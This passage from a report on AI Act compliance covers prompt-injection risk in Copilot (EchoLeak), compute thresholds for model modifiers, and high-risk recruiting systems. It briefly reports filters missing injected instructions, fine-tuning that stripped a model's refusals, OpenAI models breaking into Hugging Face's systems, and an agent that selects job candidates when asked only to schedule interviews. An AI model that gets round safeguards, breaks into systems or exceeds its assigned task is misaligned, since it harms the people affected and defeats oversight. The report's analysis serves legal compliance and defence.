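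Companies also sell filters that detect injected instructions. Willison distrusts them because catching 95% of attacks is a poor result in security. At that rate, if an attacker sends 1,000 emails, 50 get through, and the attacker can reuse the versions that worked. A filter is a useful addition to limits on access, but it can't justify loosening them.

### What only the vendor can fix

No customer could have repaired EchoLeak, because the flaw was in software that runs only on Microsoft's servers. Customers also could not have repaired a later flaw that could disclose information, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that they need take no action. But Microsoft's *CVE-2026-58617 M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* requires customers to act on a flaw in the iPhone and iPad version, so the insurer still needs someone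 to read Microsoft's security notices.

Customers also didn't know about EchoLeak while Microsoft was fixing it. A contract can require prompt notice of a breach, but a vendor has a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, because announcing it would also help attackers. The insurer should therefore assume that Copilot has unannounced flaws when deciding what it may access.

The model's resistance to injection likewise depends mostly on its developer. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, either in the model or in the software around it. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it gains from such warnings, but Willison independently reaches much the same diagnosis.

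Vendors can protect only the combinations of systems they know about. Microsoft can close a route by which data leaves Copilot, and the software firm can do the same for the claims assistant it sells. But if the insurer connects that assistant to its own mailbox and payments system, it may combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out in a setup that neither company has tested.

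## The EU compute threshold for becoming a model provider

An insurer that connects its assistant to a mailbox and a payments system has changed an AI system, but not the model inside it. To become the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the insurer would normally have to change the model itself substantially. The preamble of the European Union's AI Act says that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when this happens.

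The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind companies and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review them when experience, technology or court rulings require it. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026.

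### The one-third line

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if it has significantly altered the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk. All three are hard to measure, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion that a company can calculate:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

C_mod is the training compute used for the modification, and C_orig is the training compute of the original model. CMS calls the compute threshold a rule of thumb and treats a significant change to the model as the core of the test. System prompts and document stores involve no training, so they add nothing to C_mod.

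For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of training compute in FLOP:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 stands for about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A software firm then fine-tunes the model on 150 million tokens of insurance documents. This takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) = 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/33,000 of the threshold. The insurer's 5,000 letters, at 500 tokens each and three passes through the data, come to 7.5 million tokens. Fine-tuning on them takes about 1/670,000 of the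 threshold.

P is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. A modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which in this example means more than five trillion. Each pass over the same data counts towards the total. In one of the Commission's sample calculations, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

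A firm that doesn't know its token count can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Eight chips of a type common in AI training, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed, would take nearly 17 years to reach 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

For an ordinary model, only computing that directly changes the weights counts. For a model with systemic risk, the total also includes related work, such as generating private training examples. If the insurer had another model write 100 sample letters and kept the best ten, it would have to count the computing used to write all 100. Tests of the finished model don't count. The company's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in its best judgement, but it should document its assumptions.

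### Why the line moves with the model

The Commission expects a model to change significantly when someone trains it with this much compute. Authorities then need new documentation, as do firms that build on the model. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

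The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If the developer had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 15 trillion tokens, the threshold in FLOP would be a tenth as high, but a modifier would still need to train on five trillion tokens to cross it.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set a fixed threshold instead, at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens would have crossed it, while the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed about 71 billion. Firms adapting large models would therefore have become providers after training on much less data than firms adapting small ones. The draft also treated a developer's modifications to its own model as separate models if they exceeded the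 threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final guidelines count them as part of the original model.

### When the developer's figure is unknown

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, because the Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP have the most advanced capabilities. For any other model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that produces language as general-purpose.

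These substitute thresholds can be far below one third of the original model's actual training compute. The table compares the possible thresholds for the 70-billion-parameter model, which in this example has no systemic risk.

| Line | FLOP | Tokens needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Substitute if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
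| Fixed line in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10^21 | 7 billion |

A firm that further trained this model on 200 billion tokens would use 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 4% of the threshold if the firm knows the original model's training compute, but two and a half times the substitute threshold if it doesn't. In the second case it would presumably count as a provider, even though it had modified the model in exactly the same way. The gap can also be large for the most capable models. If the original developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is nine times the substitute threshold for these models.

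The firm may have trouble finding out how much compute was used to train the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation that developers keep for the authorities covers computational resources. What they must give to firms that build on a model includes the architecture, the parameters and the kinds of training data, but not the compute. A firm planning a large training run should therefore ask for the figure before it signs the contract. It can also estimate the figure from published facts about the model, since the substitute applies only if no estimate is possible.

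The insurer has little reason to worry about the threshold. The software firm's run on 150 million tokens uses less than 1/500 of the compute needed to reach even the substitute threshold.

### A modification above the line

In July 2025 the Commission wrote that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time and that it was meant mainly for the future. Cursor, which makes the coding agent in the PocketOS case, appears to have met it with its Composer 2 model. In March 2026 the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor's own training used about three times the compute of the original model, or nine times the one-third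 threshold.

For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Cursor's share of the total compute was 85%, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). That is nearly six times the compute used to train the base model. The extra training also seems to have changed what the model can do. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes it as rivalling leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering.

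If Cursor counts compute as the Commission does, it is well above the threshold. It could still argue that Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The Commission excludes models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and gives models that transcribe speech or play chess as examples. An agent that reads written instructions, searches files and writes programs is harder to fit into that category.

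A large modification can also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk in the legal sense. The guidelines count the compute used to train the existing weights together with the compute used to modify them. If a firm used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 70-billion-parameter model, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume that the modified model has the most advanced capabilities.

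### What the new provider owes

Most of a provider's duties are in Article 53 of the Act. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and Article 55 covers systemic risk. The table shows which duties apply to which models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
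| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

A modifier's Article 53 duties cover only the modification. An insurer that became a provider would have to document its own changes and summarise the letters it used for training, but not the developer's 15 trillion tokens of training data. Its copyright policy would cover only the data it had used.

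If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will, and state its compute to two significant figures. Under Article 55, it must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification, which makes sense because the risk comes from the whole model.

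The modifier can argue in its notification that the changed model no longer matches the most advanced ones. This might succeed if specialising the model removed most of its other abilities. But the modifier can't rely on its own safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

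Most firms that adapt a model never become its provider, so the developer's duties to them are the more useful part of Article 53. Besides the information on intended tasks and data described earlier, the developer must supply its acceptable-use policy, the model's input and output formats, and instructions for integrating the model. It must provide these without being asked and keep them up to date. A firm that builds a system on the model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, if it believes the developer has broken the rules.

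### When open source reduces the duties

An insurer that downloads a model may get less documentation, because developers of free and open-source models are exempt from several duties. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence doesn't qualify if it restricts the model to research or requires special permission above a certain number of users. It may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

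To qualify for the exemption, the developer also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. If it offers the model only on its own website and shows paid advertisements there, the Commission counts this as making money from the model. Optional paid support doesn't affect the exemption.

A modifier that has become a provider can also use the exemption, but only if it releases its own version on these terms. An insurer is unlikely to want to publish a model trained on its claims letters, because the model may have memorised details about its customers.

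### Fine-tuning when the developer holds the weights

The compute criterion applies to whoever modifies the model, but it isn't always clear who that is. When the insurer fine-tunes through an API, it chooses the training letters but the developer keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines leaves such situations to case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be important.

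If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer has to keep the documentation up to date. If the insurer counts as the modifier, the one-third threshold applies, and this run is too small to make the insurer a provider. The insurer has no provider duties in either case, so the question matters more to the developer.

Who counts as the modifier could matter a great deal in a case like Cursor's. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot credited Cursor with "continued pretraining & high-compute RL [reinforcement learning] training" and said that Cursor used the model through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI. Cursor directed the training, Fireworks ran the computers, and Moonshot had made the original weights. Cursor seems the most likely modifier, because it decided how to change the model and sells the result,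 but the footnote doesn't settle the question.

### Using a model only in-house

Placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to others, but the Commission also counts some purely internal use. A company that runs its model only for its own work can be a provider if that work is essential to a product or service it offers others, or if the work affects people's rights in the EU.

An insurer that exceeded the one-third compute threshold and used the model to handle claims could become a provider even if only its own staff used it, because handling claims is an essential part of selling insurance. It probably would not become a provider if it used the model only to draft a staff newsletter. The rule doesn't affect an insurer that uses someone else's model unchanged, because the developer has already placed that model on the market.

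In-house models received more attention after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they never release it.

### Building on a model whose developer excluded the EU

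A company can become a model's provider without doing any training. Suppose a developer outside the EU licenses its model to the software firm, and the licence clearly rules out distribution or use in the EU, including as part of other products. If the firm still builds the claims assistant on this model and sells the assistant to insurers in France, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider.

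If the licence hadn't excluded the EU, the developer would be the provider. The Commission wants someone to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU, and a developer that has refused to enter the market is poorly suited to that role.

This could be worse for the software firm than crossing the compute threshold. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its modification, but this firm hasn't modified anything, so it would apparently owe documentation and a training summary for the entire model. It may be unable to get that information from a developer that never agreed to the sale. An insurer that downloads such a model and puts its own assistant into use in the EU could be in the same position, so it should read the licence before it builds anything.

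### Small training runs and missing documentation

The most serious objection to the threshold is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training Llama 2 on a hundred harmless examples made it answer two thirds of harmful requests. If each example had 500 tokens and the training made five passes, a run of that size would be 20 million times too small to reach the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model.

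A firm that removed the safeguards from one of the most capable open-weight models with a short training run could, in principle, still meet the Commission's test, because a significant change in systemic risk is sufficient and the compute figure is only an indication. However, the European Commission's FAQ makes the figure sound decisive. It states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The firm would surely cite that sentence in its defence, but a company that works on a model with systemic risk should not treat a low figure as complete protection.

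Misleading letters from the insurer's assistant may harm policyholders, but this is not the kind of large-scale risk that the Act calls systemic. The insurer would therefore become a model provider only if the change significantly altered the model's capabilities or generality, and a loss of refusals is a change in behaviour. It would very probably remain a deployer or the provider of a system, with no duties as a model provider.

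The Commission defends the threshold as predictable and light in burden. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but a company can estimate it before training starts. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the related criterion for general-purpose models should be fairly easy for companies to check. A test of behaviour would give a result only after training, and the result would depend on the questions asked, as it did for the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Whether a company counted as a provider might then depend on the choice of questions.

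Few of the firms and individuals that adapt models could run a large developer's evaluations. Making them all providers would also have limited safety benefits. For an ordinary model, Article 53 requires documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. The documentation must include evaluation results, but Article 53 doesn't require the provider to restore refusals the model has lost. A lower threshold would mainly create more paperwork for the insurer.

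Yet some of that paperwork would be useful for modifications below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the documentation after such a modification. The law firm reads them as implying that the original developer remains responsible. But modifiers have no duty to tell the developer what they have done, and the developer of a downloaded model may not know that the modifier exists. A company that buys the modified model could therefore receive documentation that was accurate for the original model but doesn't describe how the modified one behaves.

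Based on the EU's general guide to product rules, Orrick sees an exception where a company markets the modified model under its own name. The Commission's guidelines don't state this exception, and the passage they quote from the guide is about important changes to a product, not names. A firm therefore can't be sure whether the Commission would apply the exception.

Developers can close part of the gap by contract. Orrick suggests requiring customers to report modifications promptly, supply the necessary documentation, allow audits and cover fines resulting from their own breaches. These terms suit a commercial licence, but a developer that imposed them on users of an open-source model might lose the exemption, because the licence would no longer allow free modification. The gap is therefore hardest to close for models that anyone can download, which are also the easiest to modify unnoticed.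 The insurer can still ask its software firm for a dated list of all fine-tuning since the original release, and for test results from before and after each run.

It is also unclear whether the compute from several modifications counts together towards the threshold. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case it does. At one run of 150 million tokens a month, the software firm would need almost 2,800 years to reach the threshold, so the question matters mainly to companies that train on a much larger scale. A bigger problem may arise when different companies modify a model in turn. If one firm adds 25% of the original compute and a second firm adds another 25% to the result, the additions total 50%, but neither firm has crossed the threshold.

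The threshold is reasonably good at identifying companies that have in effect made a new model. It does not show whether a modified model is still safe, so a buyer should not accept a vendor's low compute figure in place of a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Rival legal tests would give more weight to changes in a model's behaviour. Until one of them becomes law, the insurer is more likely to take on a provider's duties because of what it uses its assistant for than because of how long it trains the model.

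### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request information, evaluate models and demand corrective measures, including withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the rules apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

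A modifier that exceeds the threshold can, like any other provider, follow a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate or show by other means that it meets its duties. If it chooses other means, it can expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act gave the Commission sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If an insurer became a model provider and built its assistant on that model, the Commission would probably supervise both the model and the assistant. Under draft enforcement rules that the Commission published in October, it would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of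 ten years.

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case against a downstream modifier, so it was unclear how the Commission would treat a small training run with serious effects, or a company like Cursor whose training compute is far above the threshold. Because an investigation could begin years after the training, a modifier should keep a dated record of its token counts, its compute estimate and the assumptions behind that estimate.

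## A general assistant turned into a recruiting tool under EU law

The insurer's household claims assistant is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, but it could become one if the insurer also used it to choose new claims handlers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a similar case in which a company licenses a general-purpose chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate.

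The company has done no training, so it is far below the compute threshold for model providers. Schnurr still concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it has given the assistant a new purpose.

### What makes a system high-risk

The Act classifies some systems as high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. In insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so household claims fall outside it. In recruitment, it covers targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

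Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Human review does not change that purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The recruiting tool therefore stays on the list even if a recruiter can overrule every ranking.

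Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, as a tool that scores applicants' suitability does.

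### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) sets out when a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

| Route | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own name, point (a) | Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in use | The insurer buys a recruiting system and rebrands it |
| Substantial modification, point (b) | Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | The insurer makes the recruiting system assess staff for promotion |
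| Changed purpose, point (c) | Gives a system that was not high-risk a purpose that makes it so | The insurer prompts a general assistant to rank applicants |

An insurer that puts its own name on the vendor's system can take on the provider's duties even if it doesn't change the software. The two companies can agree by contract that the vendor keeps those duties, so the insurer should settle this before it adds its logo.

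The purpose route applies only if the original system was not classified as high-risk, which may be less common than vendors expect. Under the European Commission's draft, an assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that may be hard to rebut, since many vendors advertise their assistants for recruitment and other listed areas.

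If the vendor's assistant was high-risk from the start, a company that ranks applicants with it has arguably not changed its purpose. The vendor would then be the provider and the company only a deployer. But the company in Schnurr's example built a separate tool. If it puts that tool into service under its own name, it may be a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, even if Article 25 does not apply. The company would therefore be unwise to rely on the vendor's careless marketing as a defence.

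### Staff who only summarise CVs

In one of Schnurr's variants, a company licenses the assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

The European Commission's *Employment* page lists a system that ranks candidates as high-risk and one that only organises information from CVs in a searchable database as exempt. Staff use of a general assistant to summarise CVs falls between these two examples, and none of the page's recruitment examples describes it.

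The draft guidelines distinguish between describing an application and evaluating it. Sorting degrees into standard categories counts as preparation, but assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the job does not. By this test, a summary that lists an applicant's jobs and dates is probably exempt, but one that mentions "limited leadership experience" is an evaluation. A table that compares five candidates against the job criteria serves much the same purpose as a ranking, even if it contains no scores.

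It is also unclear whose intention counts. Suppose the insurer allows factual summaries but one recruiter in ten asks for comparisons. Schnurr points out that a system's use can gradually become high-risk through what staff do every day, without anyone deciding to deploy it that way. The Act does not specify when such habits amount to a change of purpose by the company. The insurer can reduce the uncertainty by writing down which requests are allowed and checking a sample of real ones.

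Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and companies like these would benefit from a higher threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because a full conformity assessment would be excessive for a tool that only lists dates and job titles. But a high threshold can also harm applicants, because a faulty comparison can lose someone an interview even if the employer calls it a summary.

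### A university that drafts its exams

In another variant, university teachers have the assistant draft exam questions from their course materials and write sample solutions. They then grade the students' answers by hand, using those solutions.

Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and the European Commission's draft limits this to assessments that count towards a final grade or qualification. The university could argue that its use is outside the list because the assistant does not grade anyone, but the draft counts even a tool that checks a finished exam for ambiguous wording as a listed use. That tool is exempt only because it refines work the teacher has already done and does not change the content.

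That exemption would not cover an assistant that writes the questions. The university might still argue that drafting is a preparatory task, since it happens before the assessment and involves no student's work. This argument is weaker for the sample solutions than for the questions, because if graders follow a wrong solution, students who answered correctly lose marks.

### An agent that drifts into recruitment

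The hardest variant is an assistant that its vendor turns into an agent by adding planning and tools. Suppose a manager at the insurer asks such an agent to arrange interviews for a vacancy with 80 applicants and ten interview slots, and the agent picks ten people and invites them. The Commission's examples exempt a system that schedules interviews, but this agent has also selected the candidates, which is a high-risk use.

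Nobody decided to use the agent for selection. Schnurr considers the purpose route poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Under the draft guidelines, an agent's linked actions can make up a single high-risk system only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. The Act has a separate term for use outside the intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but Article 25(1) does not mention it.

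This case is easier to prevent than to classify legally. The insurer could deny the agent access to job applications, or make the scheduling software accept only names that a recruiter has already entered.

### When a change counts as substantial

A company that buys a purpose-built recruiting system has a different problem, because the system is already high-risk and the question is how far the company can alter it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, and the July 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It has two conditions:

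- The change comes after the system is on the market or in use, and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
- The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed.

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then starts using it to assess existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider.

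The single changes in the table are harder to classify. The right-hand column applies the definition to each.

| Change | Probably not substantial if | Probably substantial if |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | The vendor planned it and the results stay within the assessed limits | Error rates for some group of applicants move outside those limits |
| New scoring weights or a lower shortlist cut-off | The vendor assessed that range of settings | The settings produce rankings nobody assessed |
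| Video analysis | The vendor assessed it as an optional feature | The retailer adds it later |
| A newer underlying model | The vendor's assessment covered such replacements | It changes accuracy in ways the assessment did not cover |
| Use for all jobs in the company | The assessed purpose was broad enough | The system was assessed only for shop staff |

The limits set in the original assessment matter when a system is retrained. Suppose the vendor's assessment allows yearly retraining as long as the percentages of qualified men and qualified women who are shortlisted differ by no more than five points. Before retraining, the system shortlists 30% of qualified men and 28% of qualified women. Afterwards, it shortlists 31% and 22%. Although the data is of the same kind as before, the gap has grown from two points to nine, so the change falls outside what the vendor planned. Article 43(4)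 applies the same idea to systems that keep learning in use, by not treating changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

New scoring weights can have a similar effect without any training. If the retailer raises the weight of uninterrupted employment from 10% to 50%, parents who took time off to care for children will rank lower. The vendor probably expected customers to use this setting, since it provided it, but may not have tested every value. The retailer should ask which values the assessment covered.

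Video analysis is the clearest case because it adds a new kind of data and new risks. The system might score candidates lower for an accent or a poor camera. If it infers emotions from their faces, it may also fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the retailer does not become the provider, because the vendor made the change. If the change is substantial, the vendor needs a new conformity assessment. A change that improves accuracy can still be substantial, since a more accurate system may treat some group worse. Whether or not the change is substantial, the retailer's own test results are out of date.

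The vendor can therefore choose how many future changes to cover in the first assessment. Covering more costs the vendor more, but it gives the vendor and its customers more freedom to make changes later and lowers the customers' risk of becoming providers. Before buying, the retailer should ask for a list of the changes the assessment covers.

Small updates can also add up. If five updates each widen the gap between men and women by one point, none may look substantial, but together they take a system from no gap to the five-point limit. Schnurr suggests periodic reviews of the combined effect, but notes that these would add to the compliance burden.

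The definition works least well when one system's output feeds another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it as planned, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has modified it.

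### What a provider owes and what a deployer owes

Whether an organisation counts as a provider or a deployer matters because a provider has to show that the system is fit for its purpose, while a deployer mainly has to use it properly. Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties.

| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Runs a risk management process for the life of the system | Monitors the system, reports risks and incidents, and stops using it if necessary |
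| Data | Checks training, validation and test data for relevance, gaps and bias | Ensures that input data under its control is relevant and representative |
| Documents and logs | Writes the technical documentation and instructions for use | Follows the instructions and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand and overrule it | Assigns competent people with the authority to do so |
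| Conformity | Completes a conformity assessment and registers the system | Has no assessment of its own to complete |
| People affected | Explains in the instructions how to interpret the output | Tells its workers about the system, and applicants that it helps to decide on them |

The company in Schnurr's example has both sets of duties, because its own recruiters use the tool it built. For recruitment systems, the provider generally carries out the conformity assessment itself. This makes the procedure cheaper, but nobody independent has to review the evidence before the system is used on applicants.

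Data governance is especially difficult for this company because it has never seen the data behind the assistant, but it can test the outputs. It could submit 500 CVs twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's, and count how often the change moves a candidate on or off the shortlist. For human oversight, it could show recruiters the full CV next to the ranking and record how often they change the order. If they never change it, they may be accepting the rankings without reviewing them.

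A company that becomes a provider through a substantial modification can reuse existing tests and documents for whatever the modification has not affected, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret "substantial modification".

### What the first provider must hand over

A new provider needs information that often only the original vendor has. Suppose the vendor knows that its assistant tends to favour whichever CV comes first in a batch. The new provider could correct for this by shuffling the CVs and averaging several rankings, but only if it knows about the problem.

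The AI Act already required the original provider to cooperate with a new one. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the duty more specific. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, cooperation includes the following, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
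- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system. It can still protect its trade secrets, so the company may have to argue with it about what "sufficient" documentation contains.

The vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors have a strong incentive to specify this, because under the draft classification guidelines a consistent exclusion also keeps the assistant itself from counting as high-risk. A company that ranks applicants despite the exclusion would have all the duties of a provider and little help in meeting them. The company should therefore read the vendor's usage policy before using the assistant, and choose another product if the policy forbids use in recruitment.

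Article 25(4) may offer another way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component to agree in writing on the necessary information and access, with no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a vendor excused from cooperation under another paragraph could still owe it under this one, and the amendment did not resolve this.

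The vendor may also not know that it has a duty. Schnurr finds no direct obligation on a company to tell the original provider that it has modified a system or changed its purpose, and a vendor with thousands of API customers can't watch them all. The company will usually have to ask the vendor to fulfil its duty.

### New dates and missing guidance

The company has time to prepare for the high-risk rules. The amendment to the AI Act postponed most of them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as recruiting tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety law, such as those in medical devices. Article 25 is in the postponed chapter. Other parts of the Act,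 including most of its transparency rules, were not delayed.

The delay was meant to leave time for standards and guidelines, but much of the guidance is still missing. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In May 2026 the Commission wrote that it was preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. By early December 2026, neither these nor the guidelines on substantial modification appeared to have been published.

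The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were also still a draft during a consultation that ran until 23 July. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The employer with the CV summaries should therefore keep a dated note of why it considers its use exempt, and review it when the final guidelines are published.

### Choosing prompts to avoid the label

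One argument against tying legal duties to training is that firms will avoid those duties by using prompts instead of fine-tuning. A firm could get similar behaviour from a long system prompt and a document store without counting as having modified the model.

This is true of the compute threshold, but few firms would benefit, because ordinary fine-tuning runs like the insurer's use far too little compute to reach it.

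A company that gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose becomes a provider under EU law, whether it prompts the assistant or fine-tunes it. Suppose one company prompts an assistant to rank job applicants and another fine-tunes the same assistant on 5,000 of its past hiring decisions. Both become providers, and the technique affects only how much work they must then do. The company that fine-tuned must also examine its old decisions for bias, because a model trained on them may learn to prefer the kinds of people the company used to hire.

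If prompting does save a firm some work, the public is not necessarily worse off, because prompting doesn't weaken safety training as fine-tuning can. The ranking may still be unfair, but the firm has to test for that whichever technique it uses.

How a company adapts a system matters more when the system is already high-risk. A vendor is more likely to have foreseen a change in its own settings menu than a customer's fine-tuning, so a cautious buyer will use only those settings. But the buyer can't assume that every prompt is safe. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, along with new tools, data sources and filters.

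A firm that wants to avoid the label has more to gain from describing its tool differently. It could call the ranking a "summary", have a recruiter approve each result, or use separate modules to extract skills, compare them and sort the list. The European Commission's draft addresses most of these tactics. Under the draft, modules are assessed together if their joint output influences a decision, and human approval alone does not change the classification. National authorities can review a classification and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules. The exemption for preparatory tasks is easier to abuse, because the provider decides whether it applies, and an authority would have to read the summaries to find out whether they evaluate the candidates.

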